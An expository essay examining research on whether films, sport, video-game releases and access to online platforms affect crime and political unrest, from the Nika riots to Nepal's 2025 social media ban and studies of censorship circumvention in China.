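Crime did not generally rise before or after games, but violent crime was about 31 percent higher than usual roughly an hour after the Super Bowl and 42 percent higher after two hours. This increase cancelled out the earlier fall in violence. Copus and Laqueur think that people who had gathered to drink became aggressive once the game no longer occupied them. The data include only 12 Super Bowls, so the exact figures are uncertain, but alcohol could explain the contrast with film audiences, who came out sober and committed fewer assaults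 for the rest of the night.

### Football results and violence at home

Televised sport also keeps men at home, where some are dangerous to their partners. In *Family Violence and Football*, Card and Dahl (2010) studied police reports from 763 local forces in areas where most fans follow one of six professional football teams. They counted assaults and threats by men against wives and girlfriends at home between noon and midnight on Sundays during the 1995 to 2006 seasons.

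Card and Dahl used the betting market to separate the effect of a result from the factors that made it likely. Bookmakers set a points spread, the margin by which the market expects one team to win. Supporters of teams that lose often may differ from other supporters in many ways, but among games with the same spread, the winner is close to random. Card and Dahl could therefore compare Sundays when a strong favourite lost with Sundays when an equally strong favourite won.

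When the local team lost a game that the betting market had expected it to win by at least four points, violence against partners rose by about 10 percent. Losses in games that were expected to be close had no clear effect, and unexpected wins did not reduce violence. Card and Dahl argue that disappointment makes some men more likely to lose control in an argument, and that people feel an unexpected loss more strongly than an unexpected win.

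The timing supports a link between unexpected losses and violence. The increase came between 3 and 6 p.m. when games started at 1 p.m., and between 6 and 9 p.m. when they started at 4 p.m. Unexpected losses to a traditional rival raised violence by about 20 percent, compared with 8 percent for other opponents. However, the main result depends on only about 80 unexpected losses, so it may be partly due to chance.

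More recent American evidence is mixed. *'Family Violence and Football' at 15* (Collins, 2026) applied a similar method to 16 teams from 2000 to 2024 and found no significant effect of unexpected losses. The data may contain an error, however. Collins classes 25 percent of observations as games the team was expected to win and 19 percent as unexpected losses, which would mean that favourites lost about three quarters of the time. In Card and Dahl's data they lost 28 percent. The new result is therefore weak evidence that the original effect has disappeared.

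Betting may now be part of the explanation. In *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence*, Arnesen and Matsuzawa (2024) used data from 2011 to 2022 and found that legal betting increased the effect of an unexpected loss by 10 percentage points. According to Collins, they found no effect in states where betting remained illegal. The increase was larger around paydays and in states where people could bet by phone, which is consistent with losing money making the disappointment worse. Rice Magazine's *The Big Number* describes a separate study in which assaults rose around games after states legalised betting.

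In Manchester, domestic abuse after football matches depended more on drinking than on the result. In *Football, alcohol, and domestic abuse*, Ivandić, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2024) compared emergency calls between 2012 and 2019 with the timing of Manchester City and Manchester United matches. In an earlier version, they reported that abuse fell by 5 percent during the two hours of a match and then began to rise. In the published article, they found an overall increase when the match was early and the abuser had been drinking, perhaps because an early match leaves more of the day for drinking. Unexpected results had no effect. Abuse seems to have fallen during matches because the men were occupied with the football, and risen later because some of them had been drinking.

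### Crowds at the stadium

Chicago has more than 2.5 million people and its football stadium holds 62,000, so television viewers far outnumber spectators. In smaller places the crowd matters more. Rees and Schnepel, in *College football games and crime* (2009), matched daily crime reports with the games of 26 university teams and found that assaults and vandalism rose sharply in the host towns on game days.

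Both effects can occur in one city. *Sports-based Entertainment and Crime Evidence from Football Games in Brazil* (Masiero, 2022) examined 430 matches in São Paulo and found that robberies fell across the city during matches, especially those with large audiences. Around the stadiums, however, the concentration of people outweighed this effect. Alcohol again seems to contribute. Philadelphia's baseball stadium stops selling it after the seventh of nine innings, and *Sobering Up After the Seventh Inning* found that nearby crime fell when extra innings gave the crowd longer to sober up. The benefit disappeared after a group of sports bars opened in the stadium car park in 2012.

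A stadium crowd can also turn against a government. In sixth-century Constantinople, most racing fans supported the Blues or the Greens, two organised factions with their own seats, leaders and chants. The emperor watched the races from a box in the Hippodrome, the city's racecourse, and crowds shouted complaints and requests to him. Ordinary people had few other places where they could address their ruler together.

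In January 532, the authorities tried to hang several members of the chariot-racing factions for murder. The scaffold broke, and two men survived, one Blue and one Green. At the next races, both factions asked the emperor Justinian to pardon them. When he did not answer, the factions joined forces and took as their watchword "Nika" ("conquer"), which fans shouted to urge on their charioteers. They attacked the city prefect's headquarters and set fires that destroyed much of the centre, including the church of Hagia Sophia.

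Justinian announced more races for the next day, presumably to restore calm. According to the chronicler John Malalas, the factions then set fire to part of the Hippodrome. They also demanded the dismissal of three unpopular officials. Justinian dismissed them, but on the sixth day the crowd gathered in the Hippodrome and proclaimed a nobleman named Hypatius emperor. Justinian's generals trapped the crowd there and massacred it. The historian Procopius, who served one of those generals, wrote that more than 30,000 people died, but ancient figures are often unreliable and nobody can check this one.

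Chariot racing did not create the anger over taxes and officials, and some senators who backed Hypatius had ambitions of their own. But the races brought tens of thousands of people together in front of the emperor, and the factions already knew how to chant and fight as groups. One revolt cannot show how often spectacle has this effect. Constantinople held races for centuries, and most race days passed without an attempt to replace the emperor.

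### From fights to revolts

None of the modern studies counted protests or rebellions, so their relevance to political unrest depends on how much unrest resembles ordinary crime. A riot that grows out of a street argument between police and people does resemble it, because it depends on who happens to be outside that night. A popular film or match could plausibly keep enough of them indoors to prevent it. Entertainment is less likely to prevent a planned march, because the organisers can avoid the night of a cup final and people who feel strongly enough to march can miss a game.

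Most assaults are separate events, so keeping 5 percent of potential offenders indoors prevents roughly 5 percent of assaults. But a demonstration of 100,000 people that loses 5,000 to a football match is still a very large demonstration. The people most affected by violent films are also not typical protesters. They are mostly young men who might otherwise have been drinking and fighting, and they are probably more common in a riot than in a march of nurses or pensioners.

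These estimates should not be scaled up to a society with far more entertainment. If every million viewers of strongly violent films reduced evening assaults by 1.3 percent, 100 million viewers would reduce them by 130 percent, which is impossible. The first viewers include many of the people most likely to fight, so additional viewers would reduce assaults by less. The studies also compare a particularly entertaining evening with an ordinary one on which people already had plenty to watch, so they do not show what would happen if all entertainment disappeared, or if it became so good that people rarely went out.

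A quiet evening also doesn't resolve people's grievances. A ruler who expected unrest on a particular night might reduce it by broadcasting a popular match, but the people organising the unrest could try again the next night.

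## Video game releases and crime

A violent film keeps a young man off the street for one evening, but a major video game can keep him at home for weeks, so games might cause more voluntary incapacitation than films. They might also do more harm, because the player carries out the on-screen violence himself.

### A known date

Surveys often find that people who play violent games are more aggressive, but as Ward (2010) explains in *Video Games and Crime*, much of this link arises because violent people are more likely to play. A major release allows a better comparison because its date doesn't depend on how any one player feels that week. The publisher announces the date in advance, many people buy the game within days, and time spent playing rises sharply. If playing affects crime, crime should change soon after the release and return to normal as players lose interest.

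Release dates aren't random, however. Suziedelyte (2021), in *Is it only a game?*, listed the ten best-selling violent games of each year and found that more than half came out in autumn, 30 percent of them in November. The weather is getting colder then, shops are busy and Americans travel for Thanksgiving, all of which can affect crime. Researchers also can't compare places that got a game with places that didn't, because a game goes on sale across the country on the same day. They have to compare different weeks, and the result can depend on which weeks they choose and what they adjust for.

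In most of these studies, a violent game is one that the American games industry's ratings board labels "Mature", meaning unsuitable for anyone under 17. Shops are not supposed to sell such games to anyone younger, but no law forbids it.

### Sales and review scores

*Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) compared weekly sales of the 30 best-selling games in the United States with crime from 2005 to 2011. It found no evidence of an increase in crime from games, "and perhaps a decrease".

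As with films, the weather could distort a simple comparison, and a rise in unemployment might increase both gaming and crime. To avoid these problems, the three economists used review scores as an instrumental variable, because good reviews help to sell a game but have no obvious direct effect on crime.

Suppose that the new games in one November week score 9 out of 10 on average, and those in another score 6. If the better games sell 50 percent more copies and crime is 0.5 percent lower that week, the calculation is:

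−0.5 percent ÷ 50 percent = −0.01

Economists call this an elasticity. Here it means that 1 percent more sales leads to 0.01 percent less crime.

The method is set out in an earlier working paper, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (2011), which covers 208 weeks from 2005 to 2008 and the 50 best-selling console games each week. It took the scores from the website GameSpot. In simplified form, the model is:

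log of crimes = β₁ × log of intensely violent game sales + β₂ × log of other game sales + month effects + trend + error

The month effects account for the usual summer rise in crime and the usual rise in game sales before Christmas, and the trend accounts for the long decline in crime. The model also includes sales from up to eight previous weeks, because people keep playing a game after they buy it.

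The largest estimated elasticities were −0.010 for intensely violent games and −0.025 for all others. If sales of intensely violent games doubled, crime would fall by only about 0.7 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues took the smaller figure for violent games as a sign that violent content makes players more aggressive, which cancels out part of the benefit. But only 105 of the 1,091 titles were intensely violent, so a 1 percent increase in sales probably means far fewer copies for violent games than for the others. Per copy sold, violent games may have reduced crime as much as the others or more.

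Their other evidence of arousal is a little better. When sales of violent games rose, violent crimes made up a slightly larger share of all crimes than when sales of other games rose. This difference was larger among offenders aged 15 to 30 than in the whole population, and there was no clear difference among those aged 35 to 50, who play less. They estimate that doubling sales of intensely violent games would increase violent crime by up to 2 percent if playing did not also keep people busy.

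However, the same age comparison casts doubt on whether games caused the fall in total crime. If they had, crime should have fallen more among the young, but the pattern was much the same in both age groups. Something else about the weeks when good games came out may have reduced crime. For example, the month effects treat all November weeks alike, so they don't account for any difference between Thanksgiving week and the week before.

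This may be why the published article, which adds three years of data and a second source of crime figures, is more cautious. Engelstätter's research institute had announced the earlier result under the headline *Video Games Contribute to Crime Rate Reduction*. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Study Finds Violent Games Reduce Violence* (2013) objected that gamers who mock weak correlations that make games look bad should not accept one that makes games look good. The review scores address part of this objection but can't show that the people who stopped committing crimes were the people playing.

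### What boys and their parents report

Suziedelyte's study uses data on individuals from a long-running survey of American families, with 3,111 observations of 2,556 boys aged 8 to 18 between 2002 and 2015. Many of the boys filled in a diary of everything they did on one weekday and one weekend day. Those aged 12 and over also answered confidential questions about the past six months, including whether they had hurt someone badly enough to need bandages or a doctor. About 18 percent said they had.

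The comparison relies on families being interviewed at different times. For example, one boy might be interviewed in October, before a popular game comes out, and another the following April, after five months in which he could have played it. Suziedelyte used the diaries to estimate how much boys play in each month after a release. Suziedelyte then predicted each boy's average playing time over the six months before his interview and compared that prediction with the violence he reported. The calculation adjusts for season, year and family background.

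Boys played about 15 to 20 minutes more each weekday after a popular violent game came out, up from an average of 45 minutes, while girls' playing time did not change. The clear increase among boys came only four to five months after the release. Suziedelyte suggests the delay arises because parents take time to persuade, prices fall after a few months, and pirated copies take a while to appear. The release date therefore only roughly marks when children start playing.

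An extra hour of play a day reduced the share of boys who said they had seriously hurt someone by an estimated 17.8 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. The result is more useful as evidence against an increase of more than about 1 point. A typical popular game adds far less than an hour of play a day when it is released, so the estimate implies a fall of about 6 points among boys aged 12 to 18, which is still suspiciously large.

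Parents, by contrast, were 15.6 points more likely to say that their son broke things on purpose when he played for an extra hour. This could also be chance, but when Suziedelyte left out boys under 12, the figure rose to 20.2 points and was harder to attribute to chance. Boys may get worked up while playing and break things nearby, as the laboratory experiments would suggest, without going out and hurting anyone. Boys also spent less time away from home after a popular release, which fits the idea that games keep them out of trouble.

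In the most recent interviews, from 2014 and 2015, parents were more likely to report that boys bullied others or were cruel after popular violent games came out. Parents interviewed in earlier years were not. Boys' own reports of hurting people, which had fallen after releases in earlier years, barely fell in 2014 and 2015. Newer games are more realistic and let players fight real opponents online, so their effects may have changed. But the samples are small, and the differences between periods could be due to chance.

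### Dutch offenders and American weekends

*The release of Grand Theft Auto V and registered juvenile crime* (2017), by Beerthuizen, Weijters and van der Laan, covers offences by Dutch males aged 12 to 18 and 18 to 25 from 2012 to 2015. The game had a very large release in 2013 and is the fifth main game in a series in which players steal cars, rob people and fight the police.

They had no daily count of players, so they assumed that the number peaked at release and then declined. For instance, if 100,000 people started and a tenth of the remaining players quit each week, 59,000 would still be playing after five weeks and 28,000 after twelve. Offences were lower when the estimated number of players was higher, in both age groups and after adjustment for factors such as the day of the week.

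This pattern is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a long-term decline in youth crime would not have reversed as people stopped playing. But the study covers only one release, so anything else that temporarily reduced crime in late 2013 would look like an effect of the game.

*Does video game violence decrease violent crime?*, a master's thesis by Jiranaphawiboon at the University of New South Wales, compared American sales of the 30 best-selling games from 2005 to 2014 with assaults by young men. An additional million sales of intensely violent games reduced these assaults by 2.15 percent between 9 p.m. and midnight at weekends. The effect was most noticeable in those hours, so it was probably smaller over the whole week.

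It is possible to check whether the figure is plausible. The United States had about 33 million males aged 15 to 29 in 2010. If each copy went to a different one of them, a million copies would reach about 3 percent of the group:

2.15 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.7

If buyers were no more violent than other young men, the estimate would require the game to prevent about 70 percent of the assaults they would otherwise commit in those hours. The estimate is high but not absurd, because buyers are probably more violent than average and the game also occupies friends who come round to play.

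Jiranaphawiboon also found that crime was higher than usual in the week before a release. The thesis suggests that gamers play their old games less while waiting for the new one, so they spend more time out. If this is right, part of the drop in crime after a release only offsets the extra crime before it.

None of these studies can detect an effect that builds up over years. Ward's study of shops allows for a slower effect, since it compares annual crime in more than 400 American counties from 1994 to 2004. Counties that gained game shops had less crime in six of eight categories. But the official figures combine game shops with toy and hobby shops. Death rates fell there as well, so the shops may have opened in places that were becoming safer and healthier for other reasons.

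### More crime after the biggest releases

By contrast, Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020) found in *Violent Video Games and Crime* that crime in the United States rose in the weeks after the release of top-selling Mature-rated games. For games released between 2006 and 2011, the increase was about 8 percent among youths and 2 percent among adults. Crime did not change after the release of top-selling games rated suitable for everyone.

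This seriously challenges the other results. If violent content were to blame, one would expect this contrast between the two kinds of game. The contrast also makes a general seasonal explanation less likely, provided both kinds come out at similar times of year.

The increase did not occur in counties that ban the sale of alcohol. Impink and colleagues conclude that games lead to crime only where people can drink, which is plausible, given how often alcohol appears in the studies of films and football. But the same pattern could arise if the releases coincided with weeks when people drink more, such as holidays or big college football weekends. Crime would then rise in most counties but not in dry ones, even if the games had no effect. Dry counties are also few, and may differ from others in many ways besides alcohol.

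The table compares the five studies that follow sales or releases.

| Study | Population and years | Measure of gaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | United States, 2005–2011 | Weekly sales, predicted from reviews | No increase in crime, perhaps a fall |
| Jiranaphawiboon | Young American men, 2005–2014 | Weekly sales | 2.15% fewer assaults per million copies, late on weekend evenings |
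| Suziedelyte | American boys aged 8–18, 2002–2015 | Releases in the previous six months | No clear change in hurting people |
| Beerthuizen and colleagues | Dutch males aged 12–25, 2012–2015 | Estimated players of one game | Fewer offences |
| Impink and colleagues | American youths and adults, 2006–2011 | Release dates | 8% more crime among youths, 2% more among adults |

The first and last studies cover the same country in nearly the same years and use the same national database of police reports, so differences between countries or decades can't explain the conflict.

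Differences in how studies measure gaming may explain part of the difference in their results. Sales figures distinguish a game that sells 5 million copies from one that sells 1 million, and they include purchases made weeks after release. Release dates treat all big releases much alike. The main sample also had only 24 big releases, so a few unusual weeks could have influenced the result. Review scores help separate a game's popularity from the season it comes out in, which release dates alone can't do.

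Results also depend on which crimes and hours a study counts. A game could prevent fights on a Saturday night and still increase theft or vandalism during the rest of the week. This would reconcile the Australian thesis, which studied assaults, with an increase in overall crime. It wouldn't reconcile Cunningham and colleagues' findings with the contrary result, because they also counted crime over whole weeks.

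The large increase among youths is especially hard to explain. If a quarter of young offenders played a new game, those players would have to commit 32 percent more crime to raise the total by 8 percent, even though the game was taking up much of their time. The diaries also suggest that most boys don't play more until months after a release. Boys who commit crimes may get new games sooner than others, but nobody has shown this.

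It is unclear why Impink and colleagues found no fall in crime after the release of non-violent games, since these should also keep people busy and the 2011 working paper found that they reduced crime. It is also unclear why an increase follows violent releases in particular. Applying both methods to the same weeks, crimes and age groups would show how much of the conflict comes from the methods. For now, the evidence is against a large increase in serious violence, and the evidence for a small decrease is weaker than it is for films.

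### The dispute over aggression

Psychologists still disagree about whether violent games make players more aggressive. In 2015 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 170 studies and found a "consistent relation" between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, according to *Violent Video Games Don't Cause Gamers to Stick More Pins in Voodoo Dolls* (Bailey, 2016). In 2020 the association added that there was too little evidence to link the games to actual violence. Critics doubt even the link to aggression. Reason magazine describes a trial in which 135 people either played *Grand Theft Auto IV* for 12 hours over three weeks or played nothing. The players became no more aggressive or less empathetic, though they became slightly more favourable towards violence. Freethink's *Grand Theft Auto 6’s delay could lead to a spike in real-life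 crime* treats the idea that games cause aggression as a moral panic that research has disproved. This is too confident, because a small short-term effect is still possible. But the dispute is mostly about hostile feelings and minor acts. Even if games increase these, crime need not rise, because people playing at home have few others around them to attack.

### *Grand Theft Auto VI*

*Grand Theft Auto VI*, the largest release in years, came out on 19 November 2026. On 1 December the police in Greensboro, North Carolina, posted a chart comparing the week before the release with the week after. Calls fell by 50 percent for robberies, 50 percent for fights, 33 percent for car theft, 25 percent for vandalism and 6 percent for burglary from vehicles. The department joked that players had been busy with the game's two main characters, but said it could not confirm that the game had any effect.

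The caveat was reported less widely than the numbers. The summary of Gunn's *North Carolina police department says crime has dropped since release of GTA 6* (2026), a Fox news report, says the police had "the numbers to prove it".

GeekRadar's *What the Greensboro police chart actually counted after GTA VI’s launch* (2026) looked more closely on 7 December. The chart gives no exact totals, but the bars for robbery appear to show about six calls falling to three. A fall of this size needs no cause. Suppose the department was going to receive nine robbery calls over the fortnight, and each was equally likely to come in either week. The chance that six or more would come in the first week is:

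ways to divide nine calls between two weeks: 2⁹ = 512

ways to have six, seven, eight or nine in the first week: 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 130

130 ÷ 512 ≈ 25 percent

By chance alone, robbery calls would rise or fall by at least this much in about half of all such fortnights, with rises and falls equally likely. The actual number of robberies may vary even more, because one gang can commit several in a few days.

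All five categories fell, which is a little more striking. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all five would fall about 3 percent of the time. But the categories aren't independent, because a cold or quiet week can reduce all of them at once. The department also chose which categories to show. GeekRadar notes that without the total number of calls, nobody can tell whether the police were less busy overall. The chart counts calls to the police, some of which turn out not to involve a crime.

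Thanksgiving fell on 26 November, a week after the release. Many people would have been travelling or at home with their families around then, and some businesses would have closed. The week before the release may also have been unusual. If crime rises while gamers wait for a new game, as Jiranaphawiboon found, the chart measures the fall from an unusually high level and exaggerates it.

Comparing these weeks with the same weeks of 2025 would avoid some of these problems but create another. According to Newsweek's *GTA drops (literally)* (2026), American vehicle thefts in the first half of 2026 were already 21 percent lower than a year earlier. A city that followed this trend would report about a fifth fewer car thefts than in the previous November even if nobody there had bought the game. The trend amounts to less than half a percent over a single week, so it doesn't explain the drop in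 Greensboro.

### A real test

A proper study would need far more crimes. If a city has about N robbery calls in an ordinary week, the difference between two weeks typically varies by about √(2N) through chance. For a 5 percent fall to be twice as large as this variation, the sum is:

0.05 × N = 2 × √(2N), so N = 3,200

Researchers would need more than 500 cities like Greensboro, with six calls a week each. They would also need daily or, preferably, hourly counts of every kind of crime instead of a selection. Figures for several earlier years would show what usually happens around Thanksgiving, and figures for the following months would show whether the crimes had only been postponed.

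A fall in crime after 19 November would not by itself show that the game was responsible. The best evidence would come from comparing cities where different shares of people played. Suppose that 60 percent of young men in one group of cities already owned a console that could run the game, compared with 30 percent in another. If assaults fell by 6 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second, the extra 2 percentage points might be due to the game, provided assaults had changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier Novembers.

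Researchers may have to use rougher measures of play than console makers, who know how many hours people play in each city. Reason's *Video Correlation* describes research published in 2014 that used game sales and internet searches about games. Search data are available by area and day, though they would miss players who never look up games online.

The ages of offenders and the times of their crimes would provide another check. If the game reduced crime, the fall should be largest among young men and hardly noticeable among pensioners, and larger in the evenings, when people play, than on weekday mornings, when many are at school or work. If crime fell equally in every group and at every hour, the game would be an unlikely cause. It was too early for such a study less than three weeks after the release, and the Greensboro chart cannot replace one.

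## What happens when governments block or open online platforms

Governments sometimes take away entertainment that people already have, often overnight and across a whole country. If entertainment pacifies people, blocking it should provoke unrest. At first sight, events in Nepal in September 2025 seem to support this.

### Nepal in September 2025

In the first week of September, the Nepalese government announced a ban on 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, YouTube and X. According to PUKMEDIA's *Nepal in Turmoil* (2025), officials wanted to curb misinformation and make foreign companies register in the country.

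On Monday 8 September, large crowds of mostly young people protested in the capital, Kathmandu. Daily Sabah's *Deadly Nepal protests over social media ban bring down PM Oli* (2025) reports that they wanted the government to lift its social media ban and tackle corruption. Police opened fire and killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban early the next morning, but protesters went on to burn the homes of leading politicians, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that day, according to Michigan Public's *Nepal's prime minister resigns following violent protests against social media ban* (2025). Crowds also burned parliament before the army restored order. Officials later counted more than 70 deaths.

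The protesters had no leader of their own to replace Oli. Thousands of people debated the choice on Discord, a chat service built for gamers, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. Nobody could check who was voting or whether they were in Nepal, but Discord's group channels and polls, which players use to arrange games, helped the protesters settle on a candidate within days. Caixin Global's *How a Social Media Ban Sparked Nepal's Gen Z Revolution* (2025) describes Karki as appointed "via Discord", though the president appointed her after talks that included the army.

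### What the ban took away

The ban added to older grievances. BOOM's *Nepal Protests Over Social Media Ban Leave 19 Dead, PM Resigns* lists a scandal over the purchase of Airbus aircraft, a shortage of jobs, inequality, and dependence on money sent home by Nepalis working abroad. Peoples' Review's *A year of Gen Z protest* (2026) describes the ban as the trigger and unemployment, corruption and nepotism as the deeper causes.

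The order of events supports this view. If people had mainly wanted their apps back, the protests should have died down on Tuesday morning, when they got them. But the police had killed 19 people in the meantime, which gave the crowds a new reason to be angry, so we can't tell from Tuesday's violence how much the ban had mattered on Monday. According to The Kathmandu Post's *Two days of Gen Z uprising, two versions of what happened* (2026), Nepal's old parties still stress the destruction of 9 September, while the new government stresses the killings of 8 September.

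Even on Monday, people had lost more than entertainment. Families used WhatsApp and Facebook to talk to relatives working abroad, and small businesses used them to find customers.

TikTok helps to separate these losses. It had registered with the government, so it stayed online during the 2025 ban, and Nepalis could still watch short, amusing videos. Some of the videos showed politicians' children enjoying expensive holidays and clothes, which added to the anger about corruption. The uprising therefore began when Nepalis had lost their messaging services but still had TikTok, their most popular source of short videos. No comparable uprising followed when the government blocked TikTok from November 2023 to August 2024 but left the messaging services online. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 ban also covered YouTube and public anger may have grown in between, but it suggests that losing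 amusement was not the main provocation.

### Egypt's shutdown

Egypt's government went much further in 2011. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled for 30 years, began on 25 January. In the early hours of 28 January, the government cut off the internet and mobile phones across the country. Gerbaudo (2013) notes in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* that it left one internet provider running, which served the stock exchange. An estimated 20,000 to 50,000 people had gone to Tahrir Square in central Cairo on the 25th, and more than 200,000 filled the city centre on the 28th.

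Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown helped the protests spread. Until then they had stayed in and around Tahrir Square, but that day they broke out all over Cairo. By 6 p.m. protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. Mubarak fell two weeks later.

Hassanpour gives three reasons: the shutdown drew in people who had taken no interest in the protests, it forced people to meet face to face, and it split one large protest into many that the police could not contain. CBS News describes how this might have worked. People who couldn't phone their relatives went out to check on them and to find out what was happening, not because they were bored, and some ended up in the crowd.

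An early version of the argument, which Slee (2011) reviewed, uses a model in which each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. For example, suppose a shopkeeper will join if at least 30 percent of her contacts do. She keeps in touch with 20 people by phone and online, and 4 of them are protesting:

4 ÷ 20 = 20 percent, so she stays at home

The shutdown leaves her in touch with only 5 neighbours, 2 of whom are protesting:

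2 ÷ 5 = 40 percent, so she goes out

During a shutdown, a man in another part of the city whose neighbours have all stayed home will see no protesters, and he may stay home when he would otherwise have joined the protest. Under the model, a shutdown therefore changes where people protest but does not necessarily increase the number who do. Slee makes a similar point and finds the evidence from Cairo unconvincing.

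Attendance would probably have risen sharply on 28 January even if the internet had stayed on. Activists had already called a protest for that day, a Friday, when many Egyptians gather for midday prayers. Turnout on the 25th had also far exceeded expectations, which encouraged others to join the next protest.

Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists and concluded that the shutdown nonetheless added to the crowds. It made the government look reckless to young people who had tolerated it until then, and sympathisers who had been following the protests online now had to go out to stay involved. The second effect is the closest the Egyptian case comes to supporting the pacification claim, because watching from home had been a substitute for taking part. But the sympathisers were watching political news, not entertainment, and interviews with 15 activists who took part in a successful revolution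 can't show how many other people reacted the same way.

A shutdown can also protect a government by hiding its violence. During Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, images of the killing of a student, Abu Sayeed, enraged the public. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) finds that these images did more to bring people out to protest than the much larger number of deaths during the later curfew and internet shutdown, when pictures were harder to share. The curfew must also have kept people at home, so the shutdown may not fully explain the weaker response, and the government fell in August anyway.

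Governments usually cut the internet because protests are already spreading, as Iran did in January 2026 according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). Shutdowns and protests would therefore occur together even if shutdowns had no effect on protest, so counting how often they coincide cannot show whether there is an effect.

### China's block of Instagram

China's block of Instagram is a better test of what happens when people lose a leisure platform, because their phones and most other services still worked. The government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, the third day of large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, apparently to keep pictures of police using tear gas from reaching the mainland.

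William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied what Instagram's users did next. Anyone in mainland China who wanted to keep using it needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets round the block by connecting through a computer abroad. The two researchers collected posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day in their sample changed as follows:

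before the block: 6,368

after the block: 3,376, or 53 percent as many

Just over half of the users seem to have got round the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes users posting several new VPN guides a minute in one online forum, and quotes one user who was "so happy to be able to use Instagram again".

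A VPN also gives users access to every other blocked site. On the day of the block, the number of people in mainland China joining Twitter, which the government had blocked since 2009, rose more than sixfold. These new users were not obviously political, as almost 80 percent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures. At first they mentioned Hong Kong politics less often than established users did, but by their second day they mentioned it about as often. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square.

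The Instagram block is a more likely cause of this interest than the Hong Kong protests themselves. The protests had started three days earlier without much effect on Twitter sign-ups from the mainland, and sign-ups did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People wanted their usual photographs, and the tool they used to get them also gave them access to political material, so the effect does not depend on anger about censorship. It should be strongest when a block is sudden, when the lost service has no good substitute and when the government rarely punishes people for evading the block. The Chinese government had handled Google more cautiously by slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014.

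Some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, about three times as many of the people discussing him on Twitter had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in a normal week of 2014. Since about six times as many people as usual had joined after the block, each of them was roughly half as likely as an ordinary new user to join in:

3 ÷ 6 = 0.5

Losing Instagram gave many people access to political information, but Hobbs and Roberts did not find that it led to protest in mainland China. The government made VPNs harder to use over the following months. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic, like a political crisis, led people to bypass the firewall.

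### Free access for students in Beijing

The Instagram users already knew what they were missing, but Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?*, tested what happens when people get access to an uncensored internet without having asked for it. The subtitle contrasts a state that hides information with one whose citizens are too entertained to look for it.

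The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and involved about 1,400 university students in Beijing, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*. Chen and Yang randomly gave some of the students free software to bypass censorship and left the rest on the censored internet. They followed the students for 18 months, recording what they read and asking about their beliefs and plans.

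Free access to software for reaching blocked sites made almost no difference on its own to what students knew about politics. Nearly half never used the software, and those who did spent hardly any time on blocked foreign news sites. This looks like *Brave New World*, since the students could reach the news but showed little interest in it.

But Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some of the students with access to read foreign news. They sent them newsletters about it and offered small rewards for answering quiz questions whose answers appeared on the Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. These students read more foreign news, and continued to after the encouragement ended. They also learned more about current events. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to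 plan on leaving China.

The students seem to have underestimated how interesting or useful foreign news would be, and they found out only by reading it. The firewall was not the only obstacle, since they did not start reading as soon as they had the software. Nor had entertainment simply left them with no appetite for politics, because they kept reading after the rewards stopped. Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look." Entertainment may have contributed by taking up time in which the students might have discovered foreign news for themselves, but the experiment did not remove any entertainment, so it can't measure that effect.

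Free access might still pose little threat to a government, because the students passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculate that demand for foreign news and sharing of it are so low that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people gained free access. The experiment also measured opinions and intentions, not protest, and planning to leave China is a way of escaping a government rather than opposing it. Students at selective universities in the capital may also be more curious about foreign news than most people, or may have more to lose by acting on it.

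### A leisure platform that helped people protest

VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network in 2011, offered music and video that Facebook could not provide for copyright reasons. People joined mainly to enjoy themselves and keep up with friends. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) uses VK to study the protests that followed fraud in Russia's December 2011 parliamentary elections.

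The study's natural experiment comes from how VK started. Pavel Durov founded it in 2006 at Saint Petersburg State University and first invited his fellow students to join. They brought in friends and relatives from their home towns, which gave those towns a head start in VK use that was still visible five years later.

The instrumental variable is the number of students each city sent to the university around the same time as Durov. Cities that always send many students there may be richer or more political, so the calculation adjusts for the number who went several years earlier or later. It therefore compares cities that happened to send more students in Durov's years with similar cities that sent more in other years. VK was more widespread and protests were more common in the first group.

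The study covers 625 cities, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and 133 of them had a protest on the first weekend after the election. If a city had 10 percent more VK users, the probability of a protest was 4.6 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 21 percent, and the number of protesters was 19 percent higher. As a check, the economists looked at protests before VK existed, including those at the end of the Soviet Union, and found that cities where VK later became popular had not been more prone to protest.

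VK seems to have increased support for the government, so the obvious explanation, that it turned people against the government, seems wrong. In cities where VK was more widespread, the governing party won a larger share of the vote, and people surveyed a few weeks before the election were less likely to say they were ready to protest. On average, political posts on VK were neutral or favourable to the government.

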